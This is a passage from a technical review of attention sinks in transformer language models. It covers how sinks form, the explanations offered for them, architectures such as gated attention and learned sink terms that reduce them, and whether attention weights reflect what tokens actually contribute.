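Li and colleagues treat the extreme value as a necessary step in forming a sink. Yang and Song report a counterexample in Qwen3, an open-weight model. They consider a sink formed at the first layer where at least half the heads give the first position an average weight above 0.3, averaging only over rows from the seventeenth token on. The sink formed at layer 3 in ten prompts and at layer 7 in forty. The extreme value appeared abruptly at layer 6 in both groups, so it came after the sink in the group of ten.

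Before an attention sink formed, there was a change in how differences between tokens were spread over the directions of the hidden state. Yang and Song compared prompts at the same layer of the same model, so that depth alone could not predict when a sink would form. Measures of this spread helped predict the sink about two to three layers ahead. On a larger set of new Qwen3 prompts, the estimated improvement in prediction was positive, but its margin of error included zero.

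They also changed the spread directly, after a layer had computed its attention, and recorded the effect on later layers. The sink became weaker in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but stronger in GPT-OSS. These changes were small, and their opposite signs are evidence against a single direction that leads to a sink in every model. They could not include the Llama and Gemma models in the comparison because the sinks in those models form too early to leave an interval beforehand. The Qwen3 result therefore limits how widely the Llama-2 account applies but does not contradict it for Llama-2.

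Kaul and colleagues go further and call sinks and extreme values unrelated problems. Their changed softmax removed the sink but not the extreme values, which they trace to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights during training. But their argument is mainly about extreme values found at all positions, and they accept that the largest ones, at the first token, could plausibly be linked to the sink.

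An experiment by Gu and colleagues may reconcile these findings. They gave each head an extra learned key that belongs to no token. The sink moved to this key, and the extreme values disappeared. Extreme values may thus be one way for a model to build a key that stays the same in every text, and may be unnecessary if the design already provides such a key.

### What the sink might be for

These accounts explain how a sink forms, but not why training produces one. One explanation is that when no other token is relevant to a head, the head can put its attention on the sink, whose short value vector keeps the head's output small.

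Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token, BOS. In their example, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

Results with the additional key also support this explanation. Gu and colleagues fixed the key's value vector at zero, so attending to it added nothing to a head's output. About 73% of heads then had their sink on the additional key and none had it on the first token, and the model's predictions were no worse. When they gave the key a long, fixed value vector instead, the sink largely returned to the first token. The resting-place explanation predicts this, because heads could no longer attend to the additional key without changing their output.

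Still, a sink pattern doesn't prove that a head is inactive. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in image models. Some had very short value vectors and suppressed the head's output. Others had value vectors of normal length and sent the same information to many positions. In those models every position can attend to the whole image, so a sink can collect information and pass it on. The first token in a language model attends only to itself, so it can't collect information from other tokens, but it could still send the same fixed vector to every later position.

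A second explanation, from Barbero and colleagues, is that the sink slows the mixing of information between tokens. Each attention layer blends hidden states, and after many layers the positions can become hard to tell apart. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares the equivalent problem in graph networks to stirring dollops of paint until only one colour remains. Attention to the first token reduces this blending because it leaves less weight for the other tokens.

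Barbero and colleagues express this as an upper limit on how much a small change to token $i$ can alter the final hidden state at position $n$:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial x_n^{L}}{\partial x_i^{0}} \right\| \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to n} \; \prod_{l=1}^{L} \bar a^{\,l}$$

Each path leads from $i$ to $n$ through the $L$ layers, and $\bar a^{\,l}$ is the attention weight on its step in layer $l$, summed over heads, with an allowance for staying in place. $C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. If most weight goes to the first token, little is left for paths between other positions, so the upper limit on the effect falls. The actual effect may not fall, and the derivation ignores how a changed word can alter the attention weights.

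Researchers changed one word in a text given to Gemma 7B, for example *greatest* to *best*, and tracked the effect on all hidden states. The effect spread much further when they left out BOS. That fits the explanation, but leaving out BOS also gives the model an input unlike those it normally receives, which could disturb its attention for other reasons.

If this explanation is right, sinks should also be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. Barbero and colleagues report evidence of both, including strong sinks in 80% of the heads of Llama 3.1 405B. However, Gu and colleagues compared sizes within five model families and found a clear increase in only one, Pythia. They found a sink even in the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters. Limiting the mixing may help explain why sinks are so strong in very large models, but it seems less likely to be why they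 exist at all.

The third explanation is that the sink is a by-product of softmax and training, and that it falls on the first token because the causal mask makes this the only token that every position can attend to. Kaul and colleagues trained a model without the mask on the first ten tokens, and one token still dominated, but it was the fifth. The sink's strength also depends on training settings that have no obvious connection to any use the sink might have. When Gu and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the share of heads with a sink rose from 15% to 41%, while the model's predictions became slightly worse.

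The best evidence for this view is that sinks disappeared in models of up to a billion parameters when Gu and colleagues dropped the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. The perplexity of 5,158 reported by Xiao and colleagues shows how badly a trained model can fail without its first tokens, but it isn't strong evidence against this view, because a model can learn to depend on a feature that another design would not need.

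The by-product and resting-place explanations are compatible. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026), Ran-Milo and colleagues cite a proof that softmax models need sinks for certain computations, in tasks where the model must respond to a trigger. On this view, the sink is useful to a head only because softmax prevents the head from giving every token a low weight.

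### What to expect in a short classification prompt

With a BOS token, the hidden state at the first position is the same for every review, in every layer, because that position can't attend to later tokens. Its value vector therefore can't carry information about whether a review is positive. Attention to BOS can still affect the predicted label, either by adding the same vector for every review or by leaving less weight for the words that differ between reviews. Without BOS, the first position carries information about only the review's first token.

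If heads attend to the first token (BOS) when little else in the prompt is relevant to them, the attention weight from the final colon to BOS should vary between heads and between reviews. A head that responds to praise should put less weight on BOS for "This film is a delight" than for a sentence without praise. Heads that put less weight on BOS should also tend to affect the predicted label more. The key heads that Yang and colleagues identified fit this prediction, but their selection method already favoured such heads.

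Under the mixing explanation, the strength of the sink depends mainly on the model's size and the length of its training texts. A twenty-token prompt has little to mix, but the sink should remain because the model uses the same trained heads for short and long texts. If an experimenter blocks attention to the first token, changing *delight* to *joy* should affect the other positions more than it does without the block. Under the resting-place explanation, most of the damage from such a block should come from heads for which nothing in the review was relevant.

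If the attention sink is a by-product, replacing the review with random words should leave the first token's share of attention almost as large. Gu and colleagues found roughly this for ordinary text. A model trained without requiring attention weights to sum to one should also be able to classify reviews just as well without a large share on the first token.

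## Models that do not concentrate attention on the first token

Several groups have trained models that can give every token a low attention weight, and these models mostly perform as well as standard ones. The groups tested them on ordinary text and general benchmarks rather than film reviews, but the results probably hold for classification prompts too, because the concentration of attention on the first token barely depends on what a text is about. If two models of similar ability give the first token very different weights, those weights mostly reflect the attention formula and are a poor guide to what matters in the prompt.

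### Weights that sum to less than 1

Kaul and colleagues add 1 to the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{1 + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

In a standard softmax, lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the attention weights, because the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor. With 1 added to the denominator, that term stays fixed, so when no token is relevant, a head can lower all its scores and give every token almost no weight. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero.

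They trained two GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters that differed only in this formula. The first token's share of attention fell from 46% to 4%, while perplexity was 22.9 with the standard softmax and 22.7 with the new one. The first token had the largest weight in 53% of query-head pairs before the change and in 2% after it. This second measure is easier to compare across the two models, because a row's total weight doesn't affect which token ranks first. (The paper's abstract gives a fall in attention from 65% to 3.3%, but those figures match the ranking measure for a larger model, which also had a different optimiser.)

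OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model from 2025, replaces the fixed 1 with a term that the model learns. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, give the formula, which in the notation used here is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{z} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

where $z$ is the learned number. With $z = 0$, this is the formula of Kaul and colleagues.

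Suppose that in the nine-token review prompt $z$ is 4, *delight* has a score of 3, and the other eight tokens, including BOS, have a score of 0. *Delight* then gets a weight of 0.24 and each of the others gets 0.012. The nine weights add up to 0.34, and the remaining 0.66 goes to no token. If the score of *delight* falls to 0, the total falls to 0.14. The head is then almost switched off, and BOS gets no more weight than any other token.

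Fu and colleagues' attention maps show no first-token sink in models with a learned term. However, no version of gpt-oss with a standard softmax has been released, so it is unclear whether the term, the model's size or its training data explains the missing sink, and there is no comparison of performance with and without the term. In the closest controlled test, Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra key with a zero value vector, which moved the sink away from the first token without making predictions worse. Yang and Song included a gpt-oss model in their experiments on sink strength, so the learned term may not remove the sink in every layer.

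### A gate on the head's output

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, keep the standard softmax and change what happens after it. If $y_i$ is a head's weighted sum of value vectors, before the matrix that maps it back to the width of the hidden state, the gated version is

$$\tilde y_i = \sigma(W_g x_i) \odot y_i$$

Here $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $x_i$ is the normalised hidden state at the attending position, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication, so each number in $y_i$ has its own gate value. A gate value near 0 blocks that part of the output, and a value near 1 lets it through. In a simpler version, one gate value scales the whole output of a head.

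Qiu and colleagues compared many versions of a model with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of which are active for any one token, and trained each version on 400 billion tokens. The table gives the share of attention on the first token, the perplexity, and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Gate | First-token attention | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
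| None | 46.7% | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| Separate value for each number in each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 | 60.82 |
| One value per head | 7.3% | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Same values for all heads | 30.1% | 5.801 | 60.06 |
| On the value vectors, before averaging | 29.7% | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Same values for every input | 36.4% | 5.917 | 59.02 |
| Values limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 | 60.05 |

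The most useful comparison is between the model whose gate has one value per head and the model whose heads all share a gate. They have almost the same perplexity and MMLU score, but the first token gets 7.3% of attention with the per-head gate and 30.1% with the shared gate. A binned profile would make the two models appear to process the same text very differently.

The gated models did slightly better than the ungated one, but the table provides little evidence that the missing sink was the reason. When the gate values couldn't fall below 0.5, the sink stayed almost as strong as without a gate, and the MMLU score still rose to 60.05. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to the gate's non-linearity, which makes the combination of value and output matrices more expressive.

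Performance differed much more in two other settings. One was training with a high learning rate, which makes each weight update larger. At a rate of 0.008, a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 44.3 on MMLU without a gate and 54.5 with one. Most of this gap seems to come from unstable training, since an extra normalisation step raised the ungated model's score to 52.0.

The other setting was input longer than the training texts. Another model with 1.7 billion parameters was tested with and without a gate on RULER, which measures retrieval from long inputs. At 32,000 tokens, a length both versions had trained on, it scored 79.5 without the gate and 79.8 with it. At 128,000 tokens, after a change to the position encoding, it scored 31.7 without the gate and 58.8 with it. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated version relied on sinks that didn't adapt to the new encoding.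 Film-review prompts are far shorter than either length.

### Whether the gate takes over the sink's work

A gate may do the same job as a sink, only where attention weights don't show it. Fu and colleagues make this precise. Suppose that the first token's value vector is close to zero, as it usually is in a model with a sink. The output of a standard head at the last position is then

$$o_n \approx (1 - a_{n1}) \sum_{j > 1} \hat a_{nj}\, v_j, \qquad \hat a_{nj} = \frac{a_{nj}}{1 - a_{n1}}$$

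The rescaled weights $\hat a_{nj}$ sum to 1 over all tokens after the first, and the factor $1 - a_{n1}$ scales the result down. That factor is a gate. It even has the sigmoid form, since

$$1 - a_{n1} = \sigma\Big(\log \sum_{j>1} e^{s_{nj}} - s_{n1}\Big)$$

In the original review example, BOS has a weight of 0.67, so the factor is 0.33 and the rescaled weight on *delight* is 0.74. A gated head with no weight on BOS, 0.74 on *delight* and a gate value of 0.33 would produce the same output. The two heads' attention profiles would differ greatly at BOS, although both heads take the same amount from the review.

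The table of gates supports this account. The sink nearly disappeared only with gates that could, like a sink, respond to the current input, act on each head separately and close almost completely. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Gates that depended on the current hidden state removed sinks when they acted per head or on each part of a head's output, but a single gate for each token left a substantial sink, and static gates left strong sinks.

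Fu and colleagues also averaged the gate, or the factor $1 - a_{n1}$, for each head in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-Next. For gpt-oss, they used the weight on the learned term in place of $a_{n1}$. In all three models, some heads had consistently high values and many had very low ones. All three designs therefore have heads that contribute little, but these heads concentrate attention on the first token only in Llama.

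The match isn't exact, because a sink scales a head's whole output by one number, while most of Qiu and colleagues' gates can scale parts of the output differently. Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, tested how much this matters in a gated Qwen model with about a billion parameters. They found that some patterns in how the attention output varied across positions closely followed the attention paid to a few dominant tokens. After the outputs were standardised, the gate preserved 74% of the variation in these patterns, against 95% in patterns that matched poorly. When they replaced the gate values with their average, the figures were 96% and 99%. Most of the gate's stronger effect on the closely matching patterns therefore came from scaling parts of the output differently, which a sink can't do.

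Gating may also leave some sinks in place. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gating removed the sinks with very short value vectors but increased those that send shared information to many positions. If language models behave the same way, high attention to the first token in a gated model is more likely to mean that the token contributes something to the output, though that contribution could be the same for every review.

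### Gemma-2 with and without a BOS token

Gemma-2, a family of open-weight models from Google, appears not to concentrate attention on the first token, even though its softmax is unchanged. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) plots attention in the first eight layers of six models on one short text, averaged over heads. Five models developed sinks at the first token, the first full stop or both, while Gemma-2 attended mainly to nearby tokens. Oh and colleagues link Gemma-2's unusual hidden states to its extra normalisation steps, which rescale the output of each attention and feed-forward block before it is added to the hidden state.

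But the claim that Gemma-2 has no sink holds best for text without a BOS token. When Oh and colleagues put BOS at the start of the text, Gemma-2-27B developed both extreme values and a sink. The 2B and 9B models also developed extreme values, but they still gave far more attention to recent tokens, especially the current token, than models with strong sinks did.

Later evidence is limited, but it also counts against treating the Gemma family as a general exception. Yang and Song (2026) left Gemma models out of one comparison because the attention sinks in these models formed too early. A profile of Gemma-2 should state whether the input began with BOS, and one short text is not enough to estimate how much attention the first token would receive across a set of reviews.

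### A comparison aimed at very long contexts

Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (September 2026) compared four designs in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* Their longest test used 768 tokens, although the title refers to the million-token inputs that some new models accept. They also planned to measure Kimi K3, which has a million-token limit, and fixed the thresholds for success in advance, but they had not yet run that test.

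The four models have about a million parameters and eight layers each. The first uses standard attention, and the second adds a gate. The third is a hybrid that repeats a block of three linear-attention layers and one gated attention layer. The linear-attention layers keep a running summary of the text instead of computing attention weights. The fourth is the same hybrid with learned weights for combining the outputs of earlier layers. Rizwan and colleagues trained each model three times, from different random starting points, to find the value paired with a given key in sequences of 96 tokens.

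| Model | First-token attention at 96 tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| Standard with gate | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Hybrid | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Hybrid with weighted layers | 20.2% | 5.7% |

The three runs of the standard model gave the first token 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5% of their attention, so the 5.5-point difference between the first two rows could easily be chance. Rizwan and colleagues call the gate result inconclusive. Their gate values averaged 0.686 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' much larger model, so the gate had barely learned to close. The hybrids' lower attention figures come from models that never learned the task. They did worse than the 8.3% expected from random guessing, probably because their linear layers lacked a correction step used in Kimi K3.

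The clearest result comes from changing the training objective. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the standard model to predict only the answer, instead of every token in the sequence, first-token attention fell from 31.6% to 4.9% and accuracy stayed about the same. With a causal mask, an even spread of attention would give the first token an average of 4.4% over the rows they measured (all except the first), rather than the 1/96, or 1%, they use for comparison. The model trained only on answers therefore had practically no sink.

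The same correction changes Rizwan and colleagues' result for longer inputs. As inputs grew from 96 to 768 tokens, the standard model's first-token attention fell from 31.6% to 12.6%. They report this as a rise from about 30 to 97 times an even share. When the even share accounts for the mask, the sink still grows in relative terms, but by much less, from about 7 to 16 times.

They conclude that the objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. Their experiment supports the claim about the objective, though even the standard model's 32% accuracy is not far above the 25% it could get by naming any value in the text. The claim about the architecture conflicts with larger experiments by Kaul and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues, who kept next-token prediction and removed most of the sink by changing the architecture.

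### Computing a profile for current models

All eight models in the film-review profile date from before these designs spread. According to Fu and colleagues, Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Qwen3 use standard attention, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 have a learned sink term, and Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 have gates. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3 as having 93 layers, 24 with gated attention and the other 69 with linear attention. The formula for the binned profile needs different adjustments for these models.

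**Missing weight.** With a learned sink term, the bars no longer sum to 1. The simplest remedy is an extra bar for the weight that went to no token:

$$P_0 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(l,h)\in S}\Big(1 - \sum_{j \le n_x} a^{l,h}_{n_x,\,j}(x)\Big)$$

Rescaling the other bars to 100% discards the share of attention that goes to no token, and the result can depend on whether the heads are averaged before or after rescaling. Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its attention on the last bin and the rest on no token, while another puts 0.1 on the first bin and the rest on no token. Averaging first and then rescaling gives 10% for the first bin and 90% for the last. Rescaling each head first gives 50% for each bin, because the nearly inactive head then counts as much as the active one.

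A gated head's attention weights still sum to 1, so the chart doesn't show that the gate can block most of the head's output. If the gate has one value per head, multiplying the weights by that value and putting the remainder in the extra bar makes the profile comparable with one for a learned sink term. A gate with separate values for different parts of the output has no single number to multiply by, so the comparison has to use the gated vectors.

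Some models use sliding-window attention in part of their layers, which limits each token to a window of recent tokens. This makes no difference if the whole prompt fits inside the window, as a single short review usually would. In a few-shot prompt of 400 tokens divided into eight bins, a window of 128 tokens excludes the first five bins from the final token's attention. If half the layers have this window, the other half have none, and every head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens available to it, then the final token's attention, averaged over all layers, is about 26% on each of the last two bins and 6% on each of the first five. A chart of these averages would appear to show a recency effect, though only the mask causes it. Plotting the two kinds of layer separately avoids this problem.

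**Linear attention.** These layers have no softmax and no attention weights to put in bins. In the simplified version that Rizwan and colleagues used, each position updates a matrix $S_t$ of fixed size:

$$S_t = \mathrm{Diag}(d_t)\, S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

where $d_t$ sets how quickly each part of the old matrix fades. (An output gate follows.) Expanding the formula gives an implied coefficient for every earlier value vector:

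$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} c_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad c_{tj} = q_t^{\top}\Big(\prod_{m=j+1}^{t} \mathrm{Diag}(d_m)\Big) k_j$$

These coefficients can be negative and don't have to sum to any fixed number, so averaging them with softmax weights would be meaningless. Rizwan and colleagues recommend reporting the number of softmax layers beside every average. For Kimi K3, a profile would cover 24 of 93 layers, and the other 69 could carry information about a review to the final colon without it appearing in the profile.

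## What a position receives in attention and what it contributes

A large attention weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because the value vector it multiplies can be short, or can point against the others and cancel part of what they add. Measures that include the value vector give the first token a much smaller share than attention weights do. The model may still need the first token despite its small share, and researchers disagree about what its short value vector does.

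### Counting the length of the value vector

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing the weight $a_{ij}$ with the length of the weighted vector, $a_{ij}|v_j|$. They tested this on BERT, an early transformer without a causal mask, using 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT places a marker at the start of each input and a separator after each paragraph. These markers, along with full stops and commas, received very large attention weights, but their weighted vectors were generally short.

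For the separator, high attention weights tend to be offset by short vectors. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This fits the "no-op" interpretation from 2019, that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing to collect. BERT also reduces the contribution of common words through shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. Rarer words had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06).

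Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the measure against word alignments, which match each English word in a translation to the corresponding German word. In a small translation model, they picked the source word with the longest weighted vector instead of the one with the largest attention weight. The error rate fell from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best layer and from 68.5% to 60.4% on average over layers. Attention weights alone were therefore already informative in the best layer.

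### Counting direction as well

Two value vectors of the same length can reinforce each other or cancel out, and length alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore measure how much of a head's output comes from each position in the direction of that output:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i \cdot a_{ij} v_j}{|o_i|^2} = a_{ij}\;\frac{|v_j|}{|o_i|}\;\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

The contribution weight of an attended position is the product of its attention weight, the relative length of its value vector and that vector's alignment with the output. Contribution weights, like attention weights, sum to 1 for each attending position, but they can be negative or greater than 1.

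Here is an invented head with two-dimensional vectors.

| Position | Attention weight | Value vector | Weighted vector | Length of weighted vector | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | 0.80 | (−0.1, 0) | (−0.08, 0) | 0.08 | −0.30 |
| Word A | 0.15 | (2, 0) | (0.30, 0) | 0.30 | 1.13 |
| Word B | 0.05 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.10) | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The output is the sum of the weighted vectors, (0.22, 0.10), which has a length of 0.24. For the sink, the three factors are 0.80, 0.41 and −0.91, and their product is −0.30. The sink receives 80% of the attention, but its contribution to the output is negative. Word A contributes more than 100% because it also offsets the sink's negative contribution.

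The sign of a position's contribution can change even if the value vectors stay the same. Suppose the sink's weight rises to 0.98 and words A and B share the rest in the same 3:1 ratio. The output is then (−0.068, 0.010), which points mostly in the direction of the sink's value vector, so the sink contributes 1.41 and word A contributes −0.43. A sink that opposes the other tokens can therefore have a positive contribution on average.

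The output in this second case is only 0.07 long, yet its contribution weights are larger than before. If someone averaged such values over heads, nearly silent heads could dominate the result. Cunningham and Muça Cirone have another version that avoids this by comparing each weighted vector with the combined output of all heads in the layer:

$$\hat c_{ij}^{\,h} = \frac{o_i \cdot a_{ij}^{h} v_j^{h}}{|o_i|^2}, \qquad o_i = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^{h} v_j^{h}$$

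These values sum to 1 over all heads and positions, so a head with a tiny output contributes little to the total. This version is better for a binned profile, where each bar would be the sum over all heads and the positions in the bin.

On educational web pages, the first token in Llama-3.1-8B received 70.8% of the attention but supplied 14.2% of the contribution. The paper gives the same values for a 3B model, so one of the two pairs may be a copying error. In a 1B model, the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%. These figures are averages over all rows of the attention matrix, so the causal mask accounts for part of the attention percentages.

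Attention weights are a better guide to contribution for tokens after the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, they accounted for 45% of the variation in contribution among later tokens, but only 8% for the first token. Among later tokens, weight and alignment together accounted for 83%, against 58% for weight and length. A contribution weight is by definition the product of weight, length and alignment, so these percentages only show which factors vary most and are not evidence about influence on the prediction. They suggest that plotting contribution instead of attention in a film-review profile would lower the first token's bar far more than it would rearrange the others.

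### Removing the tokens with high or low scores

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested whether contribution weights identify important tokens. They scored each token by its average contribution to the later positions that can attend to it, then set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero in every layer and measured the change in the model's output. In a separate run they did the same with the lowest-scoring tokens. If the weights identify important tokens, the output should change a lot in the first run and little in the second.

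The comparison covered four measures: the attention weight, the weight times the vector's length, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the contribution weight. The models were Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. The texts were school mathematics problems from GSM8K and educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, each cut to at most 512 tokens.

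Judged by the change in perplexity on GSM8K, contribution weights did best and plain attention weights did worst in both kinds of test in all four models. Adding direction brought the largest improvement. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to determine. The ranking was similar on FineWeb-Edu, except that plain attention briefly departed from the pattern in DeepSeek-7B when the top-ranked tokens were removed. Ranking tokens across all layers rather than within each layer narrowed the gap and made some results erratic.

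Llama-3.1-8B was also tested on MMLU, Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) and BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), with only low-scoring tokens removed. Accuracy held up at higher removal rates when the tokens were scored by contribution weight. BoolQ is the closest of the three to classifying a film review, since the prompt contains a text and the answer is one of two labels.

Contribution weights probably do better because they account for direction, which matters when the tests remove many tokens at once. Weighted value vectors that point the same way add up to a large change in a head's output, while vectors with mixed directions partly cancel. By contrast, zeroing a single value vector changes the head's output by exactly the attention weight times the vector's length, whatever its direction. The tests use absolute values, so they don't show whether a token with a negative contribution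 affects the output differently from one with a positive contribution.

### Small contributions from tokens that the model needs

Cunningham and Muça Cirone left sink tokens out of the main removal test because deleting them does disproportionate damage, which would distort the comparison for attention-based measures. They counted a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the BOS token was above 0.95. In an appendix, they allowed sinks to be removed too. Removing the tokens with the most attention then made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the highest contribution weights made them worse more gradually.

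Under the test's rule, heavy damage from removing the top tokens counts in a measure's favour, so this collapse supports attention weights. The paper instead treats it as a failure, because attention weights rank sinks as the most critical tokens. But the model can't do without those sinks, and attention weights came last in the main test partly because it excluded the sinks. The exclusion is reasonable if the question is which words in a text matter, which is usually what someone wants to learn from a film-review profile. It also means that a low contribution weight is poor evidence that the model can do without a position. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most measures ranked some of them low, and removing those sinks did damage early on.

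One reason is that large vectors can cancel each other. Suppose three weighted vectors are (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). Their sum is (0, 1), so their contributions are 0, 0 and 1. Removing the first vector, whose contribution is 0, changes the output to (−3, 1), which is more than three times as long and points in a very different direction.

A contribution weight is also calculated with the other attention weights held fixed. If the sink's value vector in the table becomes zero and its weight stays at 0.80, the output's length grows from 0.24 to 0.32. If the whole position is removed, as in the memory experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the weights of the two words rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output becomes (1.5, 0.5), about 6.5 times its original length.

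The appendix test zeroes value vectors without removing positions, so this redistribution can't be the direct cause of the collapse. However, the zeroing begins in the earliest layers, where, in Li and colleagues' account of Llama-2, the first token's own head output triggers the extreme value that later makes it a sink. Zeroing the token's value vector there may keep the sink from forming, which would change the attention weights in every later layer.

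### Whether the sink is passive

On the passive view, the sink only collects attention, and its value vector is too short to matter. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, confirmed that the vector is short in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, with a median length between 0.05 and 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head.

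A short vector with a very large weight can still contribute more than any single word. Mudarisov and colleagues looked for the position with the longest weighted vector in each head. It was most often the sink in about 60% of the heads in Llama-3.2-1B and 51% in Gemma-7B. In about 70% of the heads in Llama-2-7B, neither the sink nor the current token was most often the position with the longest weighted vector.

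Experiments that remove whole heads give the passive view its best support. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, zeroed one head at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head that attended strongly to BOS hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, while removing some of the other heads lowered it. They then pruned many components at once, starting with those that attended most to BOS. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tasks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%. At 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, and its accuracy on MMLU fell from 65.3% to 52.4%. A model may therefore need some of its sink heads even if it can do without any single one.

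Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, chose which heads to remove separately for each input. Across 14 models, they could zero more than 12% of heads on average and keep MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. The length of a head's output relative to the outputs of other heads in its layer best identified the inactive heads. Using attention to the first token instead missed more than 7% of the inactive heads. A head can also contribute little because it attends to several tokens with short value vectors, and an attention profile would not show this.

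In vision-language models, the same attention pattern can have very different effects. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in models with full attention, sinks among the image tokens received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image. These sinks supplied only 3% to 16% of the output vector's length, and removing their contribution barely changed its direction. Gemma-4 has sliding-window layers that can't reach the sink in the text. In those layers, the image sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, so their contribution matters. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, calling only sinks with substantial value vectors "computationally active".

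**The sink as a suppressor.** Cunningham and Muça Cirone argue that even a short sink vector is useful. In Llama-3.1-8B, it has a cosine of about −0.2 with the value vectors of later tokens, which have a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Mudarisov and colleagues found similar negative cosines, from −0.1 to −0.2, in all five of their models. Because the later tokens' vectors partly share a direction, small attention weights on many irrelevant words can add up to a noticeable contribution in that direction. A sink vector that points the other way would cancel some of it.

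To test whether the sink's value vector has a function, researchers shrank it towards zero in layers 2 to 30, on 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector got shorter, whereas it should have changed little if the vector had no function. In one head they examined closely, the shortest outputs originally lay outside the range of directions typical of the later tokens, and moved into it once the sink's vector was zero.

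They also found that a head's output is shortest at a sink weight below 1, as expected if the sink cancels the other vectors. In the two-dimensional example, with words A and B at a ratio of 3:1, the output shrinks to 0.03 at a sink weight of 0.94 and grows back to 0.10 at a weight of 1.

**The sink as a shared bias.** Sun and colleagues had described sinks as an implicit bias, a fixed vector that attention adds at many positions. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, extend this idea to models that process video, audio and text. With a single sink at position 1, a head's output splits into two parts:

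$$o_i = a_{i1} v_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The sink's contribution has the same direction at every position, and its size depends on the weight $a_{i1}$. Yoo and colleagues propose that the model uses this shared direction to organise its hidden states.

Their head removals conflict with a purely passive view of the sink. On a benchmark for audio and video hallucinations, removing a head in Qwen2.5-Omni with an average weight of 0.76 on the sink raised the overall score by 1.36%, while removing another with a weight of 0.78 lowered it by 3.91%. Heads with nearly equal attention to the sink can therefore have opposite effects. The paper lists only a few heads with marked effects, so these figures don't show how common such heads are. Sok and colleagues found hardly any in their models.

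Evidence for the shared direction is weaker. Rotating the outputs of heads towards the sink's value vector improved three scores on the same benchmark by at most 0.7 points. Letting the sink use information from later tokens improved four other scores by at most 0.25 points. Yoo and colleagues also zeroed the largest number in the sink's key, which removed most of the attention to the sink and lowered accuracy on one set of video questions from 54.1% to 48.6%. This confirms that the model depends on its usual attention pattern, but it is weak evidence about the value vector because changing the key also shifts attention onto every other token.

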